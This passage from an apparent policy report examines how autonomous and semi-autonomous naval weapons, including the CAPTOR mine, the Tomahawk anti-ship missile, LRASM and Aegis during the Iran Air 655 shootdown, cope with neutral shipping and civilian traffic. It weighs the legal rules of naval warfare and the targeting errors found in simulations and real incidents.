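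CAPTOR falls outside most of the convention's wording because it did not explode on contact with a passing ship. But the clause requiring torpedoes to become harmless if they miss does apply to it. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, ask whether newer autonomous weapons at sea are warships, torpedoes or mines. The answer matters because each category has its own rules.

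### Why CAPTOR drew little protest

The CAPTOR mine rules out several other explanations for the acceptance of autonomous weapons. No operator supervised it, so supervision cannot explain its acceptance. It was built to lie in wait, so short periods of operation cannot explain it either. The need to act faster than a human is also not the explanation, because a submarine moves slowly compared with a missile, and a human would often have had time to decide if the mine had been able to contact one. The mine could not do this because communicating under water is difficult and it was meant to stay hidden.

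The lack of clutter therefore still looks like a fairly strong explanation for the acceptance of deep-water mines, but there are others. Sparrow and Lucas say that versions of CAPTOR were in use from 1979 without significant international outcry, but they give three reasons not to conclude too much from this. The mine was fixed in place, so it seemed less dangerous than a roaming weapon. Crews on the surface may have felt safe because the Navy advertised it as an anti-submarine weapon. It had also caused no known civilian casualties, and they expect opinion to change dramatically the first time an autonomous weapon at sea hits a commercial or passenger ship.

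UNIDIR also wonders whether limited mobility explains the lack of concern. The clean record would be stronger evidence if navies had often left armed CAPTORs where other countries' submarines pass. Silence from outsiders is weak evidence of acceptance when the weapon is designed to stay hidden and lies in deep water, far from anyone who might object.

### The Hammerhead

The US Navy has since retired CAPTOR, and General Dynamics is building a successor, the Hammerhead. It carries the newer Mark 54 torpedo and is meant for deeper water than the Navy's existing shallow-water mines, according to Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*. In March 2026 the Navy added $21.5 million to a 2022 contract, and work is due to finish in January 2027, according to Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine order to enhance undersea warfare* (2026).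 The Navy says it needs more of the mines from fiscal year 2027, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy to increase production of anti-submarine mines*.

Ocean News & Technology's *Medusa & Hammerhead to Modernize Underwater Mining* says that the Navy designed the mine for delivery by uncrewed underwater vehicles. These could lay mines where no crew has been to look around, so any judgement that the water is clear of clutter would rest on information that is older or gathered from farther away.

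The Hammerhead also has communications equipment, modern sensors and more machine autonomy, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system*. If the link lets a commander switch off a mine that is already in the water, it would deal with the problem of mines that stay active after a war ends. But a navy may be reluctant to use it. UNIDIR distinguishes between whether underwater communication is possible and whether a navy wants it. Radio silence, or its acoustic equivalent, hides the weapon and protects it from interference, but it also prevents updates that would help keep its use lawful.

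### Whether the sea is empty

Experts told UNIDIR that fully autonomous weapons would probably appear first at sea, because the sea is relatively "uncluttered". UNIDIR accepts that most of the ocean holds no people and no civilian or military objects, but argues that navies have little reason to fight there. It compares the ocean with outer space, which is also vast and mostly empty but has a few orbits that everyone wants to use. The equivalents at sea include the waters around disputed islands in the South and East China Seas, and the Red Sea, where missiles have since struck merchant ships.

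An average over the whole ocean is therefore a poor guide to the density where a navy would put its weapons. The average can also change, since UNIDIR expects melting ice to bring more traffic and rival claims to the Arctic, and uncrewed craft to add to the crowding everywhere. Mines that states approved because the deep sea was empty would add to the crowding too. A mine that attacks whatever sounds like a small submarine could also mistake an underwater survey drone for one.

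The ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026) likewise describes navies operating in congested coastal waters and discusses how to protect merchant ships and their crews from modern naval war. These concerns apply mostly to weapons that attack ships. They apply less to CAPTOR, whose target profile excludes surface traffic, although coastal waters also have more of the cables and rigs around which civilian submersibles work.

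Sparrow and Lucas complicate this dispute. They think it is easier to tell military from civilian vessels at sea than to tell fighters from civilians on land, because there are fewer potential targets and because radar and sonar distinguish ships better than cameras and other sensors distinguish targets on land. But they also think it is harder to keep military and civilian traffic apart at sea, because the ocean has no streets or front lines, the high seas are open to everyone, and trade continues in wartime. The sea therefore suits a weapon that can identify its target better than it suits one that needs an area with nothing else in it. Schmitt and Thurnher's example of a weapon that cannot distinguish at all, fired on the high seas far from shipping routes, depends on the separation that Sparrow and Lucas say is difficult.

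### Four hard cases

Sparrow and Lucas expect that if machines learn to distinguish lawful targets anywhere, it will be at sea, and that submarines are the easiest targets. Sparrow is more pessimistic than Lucas about what such weapons can judge, but they agree on four cases in which even a good naval weapon would struggle.

A neutral country's warship may carry the same guns and have the same tonnage as an enemy's, which makes the two hard for an autonomous weapon to distinguish. This may not be a problem if the enemy's ships have distinctive radar or acoustic profiles. Otherwise the weapon would have to identify whose ship it is from the ship's recent behaviour and how threatening its position is. A designer could avoid the problem by restricting the weapon to ships that are firing, but it would then be of little use for ambushes or for closing off an area.

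An enemy crew that clearly surrenders is no longer a lawful target. Crews signal surrender with lights, flags and changes of posture, which a weapon might fail to recognise. Sparrow and Lucas imagine warships carrying a surrender beacon that any autonomous weapon could detect. That would make surrender easier to recognise, though an enemy would be tempted to switch the beacon on without surrendering.

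A warship may also be too badly damaged to fight, or even to signal. Human officers can sometimes tell from the way a ship lists and from what they know about how crews behave. Sparrow and Lucas say nobody should use an autonomous weapon until it can recognise this at least as well as human officers can.

Some merchant ships become lawful targets by carrying troops or otherwise contributing effectively to military action. An acoustic signature does not show what a ship is carrying, and an autonomous weapon is unlikely to be able to stop the ship and search it.

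The seriousness of the surrender and damage cases depends partly on whether one thinks of the machine as a weapon or a vessel. Sparrow and Lucas call it a tragedy but not a crime when a submarine's torpedo sinks a ship whose crew surrendered after the torpedo was fired. It is a war crime for a ship to fire on a crew that has already clearly surrendered. An autonomous torpedo that waits for days doesn't fit clearly into either case, and they suggest that the delay might weaken our confidence that the weapon discriminates well enough. With a weapon like CAPTOR, a crew could surrender long after the people who laid the weapon had left.

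### Asking a human when in doubt

One apparent solution is for the weapon to consult a human whenever the risk of hitting the wrong target exceeds some threshold. Sparrow and Lucas reply that this assumes a machine can assess its own risk of error more easily than it can identify the target, which may be false.

Suppose the weapon must refer an attack to a human if it calculates a risk of error above 5%, and a neutral submarine of the same class as the enemy's passes by. The sound matches almost perfectly, so the weapon calculates a 1% risk and attacks without referral. The rule would send muffled and distorted sounds to a human but allow an attack on a neutral submarine that was heard clearly. Radar detectors whose confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell in new clutter had much the same weakness.

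Submersibles also can't easily consult a human operator, because transmitting may reveal their position and they need a link that an enemy can't cut. Sparrow and Lucas think human supervision may work against an enemy that can't attack communications, but they doubt that navies will find it attractive in the longer term.

The San Remo Manual, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, requires attackers to take "all feasible measures" to find out whether anything in the area is not a military objective. Feasibility depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own people. An uncrewed submersible has nobody aboard, so Sparrow and Lucas suggest that the law might require more of it than of a crewed one, such as using active sonar, surfacing for a better look or waiting for authorisation. A navy could answer that losing the machine would endanger the sailors who rely on it.

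### Whether naval law makes more room for autonomy

Some lawyers think that debates about autonomous weapons have paid too much attention to land. Nicholas Kadlec makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems in Warfighting at Sea*, which the US Naval War College posted in its online collection in 2025. He argues that the usual worry about telling fighters from civilians in a city is a poor starting point for naval war. Both the fighting and the law are different at sea, and he thinks these differences may make autonomous systems easier to accommodate and reduce some of the risks.

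*Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* (James Kraska, 2025) describes how the law at sea differs from the law on land. Kraska, who teaches at the same college and thanks Kadlec for reviewing the article, says that naval forces fight from platforms such as warships, submarines and aircraft. An attacker weighing civilian harm counts civilians near the platform but not those aboard it. Attackers also need only take reasonable precautions, which Kraska considers a lower standard than the one on land.

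The rule about platforms simplifies an autonomous weapon's task for a reason largely unrelated to clutter. A torpedo doesn't need to detect whether a destroyer has civilian technicians aboard, even in a crowded port. By contrast, Kraska justifies the lower standard of precautions by saying that civilians are less likely to be caught up in a naval war. This turns the argument from empty surroundings into a general rule, which covers a busy strait as well as the mid-Atlantic, even though the reason for it is much weaker in the strait.

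The San Remo wording that Sparrow and Lucas rely on points towards a stricter duty than Kraska's, so the two sides disagree about the law as well as the machines. The lenient rules also apply only to attacks on targets at sea. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg's article "AI and Naval Operations", in the International Law Studies volume *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), distinguishes these from attacks launched from the sea against land. A weapon that benefits from the lenient rules in open water loses that benefit when it is used against a harbour town.

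### An ocean with only the enemy in it

Sparrow and Lucas raise several objections beyond their four hard cases. Some of these would still apply in an ocean that contained no vessels except the enemy's warships and submarines, so they do not depend on clutter.

| Objection | In an ocean with only the enemy's fleet |
|---|---|
| The weapon may attack a neutral warship | Disappears |
| It cannot judge what a merchant ship is carrying | Disappears |
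| Fear of it keeps civilian ships in port | Disappears, unless that fear is what emptied the ocean |
| It may not recognise surrender or a disabled ship | Remains |
| The war may end while it is still active | Remains |
| Wreckage and pollution may spread | Remains |
| No human decides on the killing at the time | Remains |
| It may leave survivors in the water | Gets worse |

Sparrow and Lucas argue that even a very reliable weapon could violate freedom of navigation if captains were too afraid to sail near it. An observer who later counted the ships would find little clutter and might conclude that the weapon was in a suitable place, when in fact fear of the weapon had kept ships away.

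Nobody can clear surrendered or disabled ships from the area beforehand, just as nobody can clear surrendering soldiers from an emptied valley. CAPTOR's narrow target profile probably helps more here than its location does, because a submarine crew that wants to surrender will normally surface, and the torpedo attacks only submerged targets. A weapon that hunted surface ships in the same empty water would lack this safeguard for surrendering crews.

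Rescue is harder in an empty ocean, where the uncrewed vessel that sank a ship may be the only other vessel for hundreds of kilometres, whereas in a shipping lane a passing freighter might pick up the survivors. Sailors have a long-standing duty to help people lost at sea, including enemies once an engagement is over, if they can do so without endangering their own ship. Although nobody expects a cruise missile to rescue anyone, Sparrow and Lucas think that large armed vessels without crews might have to carry life rafts or emergency beacons.

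## Long-range anti-ship missiles and merchant shipping

CAPTOR could ignore merchant ships because its torpedo attacked only submerged targets. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) lacked this advantage because it searched for ships on the surface, hundreds of kilometres from where it was launched, in seas that merchant ships also used. The US Navy introduced it on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, and had withdrawn it by 1994 without firing one in combat. There are plausible reasons for the withdrawal other than clutter, so it is not clear evidence that clutter decides what navies accept.

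### Finding a ship beyond the horizon

A surface warship's sensors reach about 30 nautical miles and a submarine's about 10 (a nautical mile is 1.85 km). TASM had a range of about 250 nautical miles, so others had to find the target. *Outlaw Shark*, Jerry Holland's history of the 1970s experiment of that name, describes how the Navy did this. Satellites picked up ships' radio and radar signals. Intelligence centres on shore combined these with other reports and sent the positions by satellite radio to the firing ship or submarine.

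According to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, data took several hours to get from sensor to shooter in the early 1970s and usually less than an hour in the finished system. In the Outlaw Shark exercise, a submarine received some data only six minutes after the detection.

The target kept moving during the delay, and also during the flight. At about 475 knots, TASM needed roughly half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. If nobody knows the target's heading, it could by then be anywhere inside a circle, the area of uncertainty:

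radius = ship's speed × (age of the report at launch + missile's flight time)

For a target moving at 30 knots, and an invented density of one merchant ship per 1,000 square nautical miles, this gives:

| Age of the report at launch | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Merchant ships inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 19 | 1,100 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 46 | 6,600 | 7 |
| 4 hours | 136 | 58,000 | 58 |

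These are worst cases, because crews estimated the target's course and speed and projected them forward, which shrinks the circle. But its area grows with the square of the elapsed time, so even if traffic is no denser, a slow report leaves many more ships in the area the missile must search. In a sea with no other ships, an old report only makes the missile burn more fuel searching.

TASM did have to search for its target. Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the programme, modelled its behaviour on the American scout bombers at the Battle of Midway in 1942. In a test in December 1976, the missile flew 175 nautical miles towards the target and then another 173 in a search pattern before finding it 240 miles from the launch point. Holland calls this the first long flight by an anti-ship cruise missile with no link to a controller. Searching used up much of the missile's range. It could fly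 about 450 nautical miles, but its effective range was only about 250, according to Naval Gazing.

The reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes the last stage of the missile's flight. The missile began to weave some distance short of the target's expected position. It used a receiver to search for enemy radars and its own radar to search for a ship to lock on to. Its radar was nearly identical to that of the Harpoon, the Navy's shorter-range anti-ship missile.

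A radar echo alone is a crude target profile, since a large merchant ship also returns a strong one. The Navy could set the receiver for radar emissions characteristic of the intended target, which was supposed to narrow the profile. This did not work if the target kept its radars off, though Naval Gazing points out that warships tend to switch them on when they detect an incoming missile. Some reports say the receiver could recognise only the height-finding radar of one class of Soviet helicopter carrier, which had two ships.

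Whether TASM counts as an autonomous weapon is debatable. A person chose a particular ship before launch, which may put the missile outside even the ICRC's broad definition. But the missile had only an approximate position and a type of signal to find that ship by, and if several ships in the area matched, it selected which one to attack.

### Keeping track of the neutrals

The Navy tried to deal with clutter by locating it. The intelligence centres tracked Soviet warships and the other vessels near them, which Holland calls the "background", and sent both sets of positions to the firing ship. The crew then planned a flight that gave the missile the best chance of detecting the target without detecting a merchant ship. If a tanker lay just south of a Soviet cruiser, for example, the crew might bring the missile in from the north.

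This was an early form of certifying an environment. It set a lower standard than the argument from empty surroundings seems to require, because the sea could be full of ships as long as few came within the seeker's view. It was also clear who was responsible for the decision, since in the 1976 test the launching ship's crew controlled all the targeting and planned the whole mission.

*Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* (Hatch, Luber and Walker, 1992) explains that the onboard control system helped the crew by selecting search patterns and computing a probability of success. This probability did not measure the danger to neutral ships. It could be low with no neutral ships nearby if the targeting report was old, or fairly high with a ferry close by.

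The plot of neutral ships had gaps too. The satellites could detect only vessels that were emitting a signal, so a fishing boat with no radar might not appear unless an aircraft spotted it. Positions were estimated between reports, so a merchant ship that changed course could be inside the planned search area while the plot showed it outside.

According to GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), written before the missile entered service, the Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978 found its ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon "seriously limited". Ship identification was one of the two weakest parts. The tests took place in a structured environment, had no specific criteria for success and depended heavily on the scenario. GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended a more realistic assessment, based on the situations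 in which the Navy was most likely to need such missiles.

The tracking system turned out to be more useful than the missile. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the coalition used it to enforce the blockade of Iraq, sending boarding parties to suspicious ships instead of checking every vessel. If a ship was wrongly identified, the boarding party would discover the mistake during an unnecessary inspection, whereas a TASM fired at the ship could have sunk it.

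### The simulation of 139 missiles

Naval Gazing gives the results of one simulation from the 1980s. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the reported hits.

| Result | Missiles | Share of those fired |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended target | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| Unaccounted for, presumably misses | 61 | 44% |

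The Navy wanted 90% of the missiles to hit the intended target, but only 12% did. Hits on neutral ships account for little of the shortfall. If the eight missiles that struck neutral ships had struck the intended target instead, the success rate would have risen only to 18%. Far more of the missiles went to other enemy warships or hit nothing.

The 53 hits on other enemy ships were not false attacks, because a second Soviet warship is also a valid target. Naval Gazing considers it "not a bad performance at all" that half the missiles hit some enemy ship. A neutral government would have cared most about the eight hits on neutral ships, or one for about every 17 missiles fired and one for every two hits on the intended target.

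Naval Gazing names no source for the simulation that produced eight hits on neutral ships, and does not describe its design. It credits Norman Friedman's book *Network-Centric Warfare* with most of the details about targeting, which may or may not include these numbers. The number of neutral hits depends on how many neutral ships the designers included, how old they made the targeting reports and whether the enemy's radars were on. A scenario in the mid-Atlantic might have produced no neutral hits, and one in the Strait of Gibraltar many more than eight. The figures show that analysts at the time expected some neutral losses, but they cannot be used to estimate the real rate.

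Some analysts left out neutral ships. *An Analytical High Value Target Acquisition Model* (Becker, 1986), a master's thesis, calculates a missile's chance of finding one valuable ship among its escorts. Becker assumes the escorts are scattered at random, the same assumption used in the false-attack formula for search munitions. All the wrong targets in this model are enemy ships, so it covers the risk of wasting a missile but not the risk of sinking a neutral freighter.

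### Jagvivek and Hanit

Real missiles have also hit merchant ships. On 11 December 1988, during a US exercise off Hawaii, an aircraft from the carrier *Constellation* launched a Harpoon that struck the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* and killed one of its crew. The missile carried only a dummy warhead. The Navy had published a warning for ships to stay out of the exercise range, but the *Jagvivek* reportedly left port before receiving it.

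A missile range is about the closest thing at sea to an officially cleared area. The clearance failed because it relied on every captain hearing a notice, a weakness it shares with the 1907 rules on mines. Harpoon could not detect this failure. Once launched, it flew to the area around the target's reported position, switched on its seeker and attacked without further input from the crew that fired it.

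The second strike took place in war, on 14 July 2006, when Hezbollah fired anti-ship missiles, generally identified as Chinese-designed C-802s, from the Lebanese coast. One hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* and killed four sailors. Farther out to sea, another hit a merchant ship with an Egyptian crew and reportedly sank it. It is unclear whether that missile had flown past the *Hanit* or Hezbollah had aimed it at a different Israeli ship. Either way, a radar-homing missile that misses its target can lock on to another ship, which is likely to be civilian off a busy coast.

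Neither strike led to new international limits on radar-homing missiles, although Sparrow and Lucas predict that such a hit would change opinion. Perhaps people did not think of these missiles as autonomous, since in both cases the people who fired them had meant to hit something else. The *Jagvivek* strike looked like a range accident, and in 2006 the deaths of four Israeli sailors overshadowed the damage to the merchant ship.

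### Why the Navy gave up the missile

The disappearance of the Soviet fleet best fits the date of TASM's withdrawal. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the Navy dropped TASM within about three years. Naval Gazing connects the two events, and Holland says the end of the Soviet surface navy made the memory of Outlaw Shark fade. Part of the case for TASM had been that Soviet captains would have to fear attack at any moment from an enemy they couldn't see, and this psychological argument no longer applied once the Soviet fleet was gone.

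The need for TASM had been doubtful even before that. In 1981 GAO called the threat "relatively low" and noted that nobody had officially approved the mission the Navy wanted the missile for. Each TASM cost about $4.4 million, compared with $886,000 for a Harpoon. CIMSEC's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2* estimates that the Navy had bought only about 600 TASMs by 1995, roughly a tenth of its Harpoon stock, and argues that the Navy never truly integrated TASM into the fleet.

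But Harpoon stayed in service after losing the same opponent. It had nearly the same seeker, it also attacked without further human action, and it had killed a merchant seaman. The obvious difference is Harpoon's shorter range. Early versions flew about 60 nautical miles, which takes around eight minutes, and a ship at 30 knots moves only about four miles in that time. The comparison supports the U.S. Naval Institute's explanation that TASM was short-lived because the fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away. Harpoon's lower price and its usefulness against smaller navies may also have helped keep it in service.

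However, poor targeting data cannot explain the timing. The Navy knew about the problem in 1978 but still deployed the missile and kept it at sea for a decade, during which the reports began to arrive faster.

Merchant traffic is another plausible explanation for TASM's demise, but neither Holland nor the U.S. Naval Institute gives it as a reason, and the dissatisfaction that Naval Gazing reports was about missing the intended target. On this account, the Navy expected to fight nearer to coasts once the Soviet fleet was gone, and a missile that picked its own ship would have been too dangerous to neutrals there. The concern was certainly real in later years. Aviation Week's *US Navy* (2012) describes growing sea traffic as a major challenge for anti-ship missiles because of the risk of collateral damage.

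Merchant traffic was also already a problem before the 1990s. Soviet deployments in the Mediterranean, one of the world's busiest seas, helped start the effort, and the Outlaw Shark team simulated its launches there. The Navy had therefore accepted the missile for use in cluttered water, at least on paper and against an opponent it took seriously.

These explanations are hard to separate because poor data matters most when other ships are near the target. A fleet that cannot identify distant ships may mistake one of them for the target, so clutter probably did count against TASM in that sense. There is much less evidence that the Navy withdrew the missile out of concern for civilians, since hitting the wrong escort would be a failure even with no civilians nearby.

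The Navy also had another use for its TASMs, which technicians could convert into land-attack Tomahawks. It had launched 297 land-attack Tomahawks in the Gulf War, and politicians wanted more. *The Dawn of Cruise Missile Diplomacy* (Sparks, 1997) describes a plan to rebuild 1,253 older Tomahawks of both types.

The Navy's next project suggests that it still wanted to hit distant ships. In 1994 Hughes began work on a Tomahawk for use against both ships and land targets. It was to have a seeker that formed an image of the target, and the designers were considering a data link through which operators could redirect it in flight. Both would have addressed the identification problem. The Navy cancelled the project in May 1996 because it cost too much, so it cannot have wanted this capability very strongly.

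### Choosing one ship from a group

American forces now have a successor, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says it can find and destroy a particular ship within a group while depending less on outside intelligence, data links and satellite navigation. In a 2013 test off California, it flew the last part of its route without contact with its operators and hit the right one of three ships, although three ships on a test range create little clutter.

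The manufacturer's claim mainly concerns the kind of error that accounted for 53 missiles in the TASM simulation. On the open ocean, a seeker that can tell a cruiser from its escorts should usually also be able to tell a warship from a merchant ship, because a container ship looks nothing like a cruiser. Near a coast, it may face a small patrol boat among fishing vessels of the same size, and success against a group of large warships is little evidence that it could tell them apart.

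The Navy is also putting a new seeker into the Tomahawk to make the Maritime Strike Tomahawk. *Pigeons Sitting on Stacked Containers Blasted by Tomahawk Missile* (Almeida, 2015) describes an early step, a January 2015 test in which, according to the Navy, a Tomahawk hit a moving ship for the first time. The missile struck a stack of containers on the ship's deck. The programme manager presented the test as a demonstration of long-range communications, so it did not test whether the missile could recognise a ship unaided.

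A data link could remove TASM's worst weakness by letting someone correct the target's position, or call off the attack, during the flight. But Aviation Week describes the new generation as missiles that use other sensors through a network and "can still function if communications are down". A commander who relies on the link to protect merchant ships must decide what the missile should do if the link fails. If it continues the attack, it has a better seeker than TASM, but still no one can correct the target's position or call it off.

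The seeker for the anti-ship Tomahawk has been difficult to build. In 2016 the U.S. Navy asked for $434 million to start modifying 245 Tomahawks for use against ships, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) scheduled an initial capability for 2022. The Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR)* (2023) gives a later date of September 2027, with a more limited early capability in 2025. It attributes part of the rising cost to trouble integrating the active and passive sensors with the missile's processor.

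The Navy conducted no operational tests of the Maritime Strike Tomahawk in fiscal year 2024, according to *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. DOT&E had too little data to assess whether the missile works. The Navy had not yet written the programme's requirements or given DOT&E a test plan that covered it. The fuzing seemed to perform as designed, but fuzing concerns what happens after the missile has found a ship.

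DOT&E had earlier said that an adequate assessment would take 16 test flights, supported by a simulation that runs the missile's actual software. The simulation matters a great deal for clutter because 16 flights are too few to measure rare mistakes. If the new missile hit a neutral ship about 6% of the time, as TASM did in the 1980s simulation, there would still be a nearly 40% chance of no neutral hits in 16 flights through similar traffic. Live tests on that scale can show whether the missile usually finds its target, but estimates of mistakes that happen once in 20 or 100 flights will mostly have to come from simulation, and they will depend on the traffic chosen for it.

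The Navy may already have used the maritime Tomahawk. In *Black Tomahawk Cruise Missile Seen For The First Time*, Rogoway (2026) examines a photograph that the Navy released during its strikes on Iran in February 2026. It shows a destroyer launching a glossy black Tomahawk, which Rogoway thinks is probably the maritime version, partly because LRASM has a similar coating. The photograph does not show the missile's target.

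## Air defence in crowded skies: the Gulf, Iraq and the Red Sea

TASM had to pick out one ship among others. Air-defence crews instead have minutes or seconds to decide whether something unidentified flying towards them is an attack. Investigators have reconstructed how American crews mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, two coalition jets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and one of the US Navy's own jets over the Red Sea in 2024.

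### An airliner from a military airfield

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, thought the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft "primarily for the open ocean environment" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988).

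The skies over the Gulf were much more crowded than those over the open ocean. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters. In one week that July, at least 1,775 airline flights passed through the control centre in Oman. Bandar Abbas was both a civil airport and a military airfield.

An unidentified aircraft that had just left Bandar Abbas was less likely to be an airliner than those totals suggest. Fogarty's team listed ten airline flights from there on 3 July, but several share a flight number and departure time, so there were probably six take-offs. Only Flight 655 was due to cross the Gulf. Iran had also moved at least one F-14 fighter to the airfield. A less redacted copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report lists one F-14 patrol from there every day from 25 June to 2 July, and on the last two days the patrol began at about 0700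 Greenwich time. Flight 655 was due to leave at 0620 but took off at 0647, closer to the fighter's recent departure time than to its own scheduled one.

The *Vincennes* was also fighting Iranian small boats, having opened fire on them four minutes before the airliner took off. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake the year before, and the Navy had since told its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. An order like that makes a ship less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to fire on something that isn't attacking. Designers of search munitions face the same trade-off.

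### What the system recorded and what the crew believed

An aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. Militaries call this IFF, for "identification friend or foe". Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Aegis recorded the airliner's codes, height and speed on tape, and analysts later compared the tapes with what the ship's crew remembered.

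| Minutes after take-off | What Aegis recorded | What people in the control room reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, Mode III code | "Unknown assumed enemy", under a standing order |
| 3 | Mode III code only; 6,160 feet and climbing | A Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 6 | 11,000 feet and climbing | Height falling, speed rising |
| 7 (missile launch) | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | About 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |

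The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had pointed the query equipment at Flight 655 as it took off, then left it pointing at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Investigators think a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas replied, and that unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. The crew attributed the reply to the airliner, a mistake they would not have made over an empty ocean, where there would have been no second aircraft to reply.

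Nobody has fully explained the false reports of descent. One petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, and Fogarty thought he might have read out the range when others expected the height. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what they are looking at unconsciously fit new data to that belief. The large screens in front of the captain could not show height. His chief adviser on air defence had a console that would have shown the aircraft climbing, but did not check it. Investigators concluded that the 7,800 feet one supervisor remembered was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

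A human made the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers asked his commander for permission to attack the aircraft at 20 nautical miles, held off when it reached that distance, and turned the firing key when it was just over ten miles away. By then he had known of the possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds. Even the ship's one working Phalanx gun had a hold on firing, although it was switched to automatic.

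Two levels of human approval did not catch the error, because the commander who agreed to the attack was on another ship with no usable live data link and was judging the same mistaken report that Rogers had. About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate USS *Sides* had independently judged the aircraft to be no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular airline flight, but the officer they said they told did not remember hearing it. Aboard the *Vincennes*, one officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

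What we know about the case depends heavily on the tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in his first public account that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. It was actually climbing and inside the corridor. A count of false attacks that relied on crews' own reports would miss some.

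### Whether a machine would have held fire

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his system. It is tempting to conclude that an autonomous weapon would have spared the airliner, but that depends on its target profile. A profile that excluded climbing aircraft with civil codes would have spared it. A profile that followed the ship's orders might not have. The U.S. Department of Defense report shows that those orders labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Flight 655 was also flying straight at the ship without answering its calls. (The regional commander later said he would have the labelling order corrected.)

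An enemy could easily exploit a profile that spared anything resembling an airliner. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes and followed civil air routes. Standing orders also warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. If a crew took this warning seriously, almost nothing an airliner did at medium height could show that it was harmless. On radar, a loaded Airbus also looked much like a fighter, because the ship's operators could not tell how big a contact was.

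Crowe attributed the problem to geography rather than a fault in Aegis. The airfield was only 47 nautical miles from the ship, so the radar's long range gave the crew little extra time. If the same aircraft had first appeared 150 miles away over open ocean, flying at 380 knots, it would have taken 22 minutes to come within ten miles of the ship, instead of the roughly seven it took from Bandar Abbas. With the extra time, the crew could have queried its code several times and noticed that it was climbing. A crowded coast therefore adds ambiguous objects and leaves less time to sort them out.

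### Warnings that nobody could answer

The crew of the *Vincennes* treated the airliner's silence as evidence that it was hostile. But seven of the challenges went out on a military distress frequency that the Airbus had no equipment to receive, according to findings by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (UPI, 1988). The crew also called on the civil distress frequency, but the pilot was probably listening to air traffic controllers during the busy minutes after take-off.

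Even if the pilot had been listening, he might not have known that the ship was calling him. The warnings were addressed to an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter" at a given course and speed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, only one was clear enough, and the *Sides* sent it about 40 seconds before the *Vincennes* fired. Clutter confuses pilots as well as ships' crews, because when dozens of aircraft are nearby, each pilot can reasonably assume that "unknown aircraft" means somebody else.

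Answering a warship's challenge could be dangerous too. On 8 June 1988 USS *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly hit another airliner.

In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews evidently recognised most airliners without having to challenge them. But this experience also gave them good reason to think that any aircraft they did challenge was military, and hardly any practice in challenging airliners.

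The investigators found no negligence by anyone in the Navy. The regional commander still sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense ordered withdrawn. If the official judgement was right, a trained crew with accurate instruments acted reasonably and still killed 290 people because the surroundings misled them. That weakens any argument that clutter is a problem only for autonomous weapons.

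### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the coalition used it against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars such as the Patriot's.

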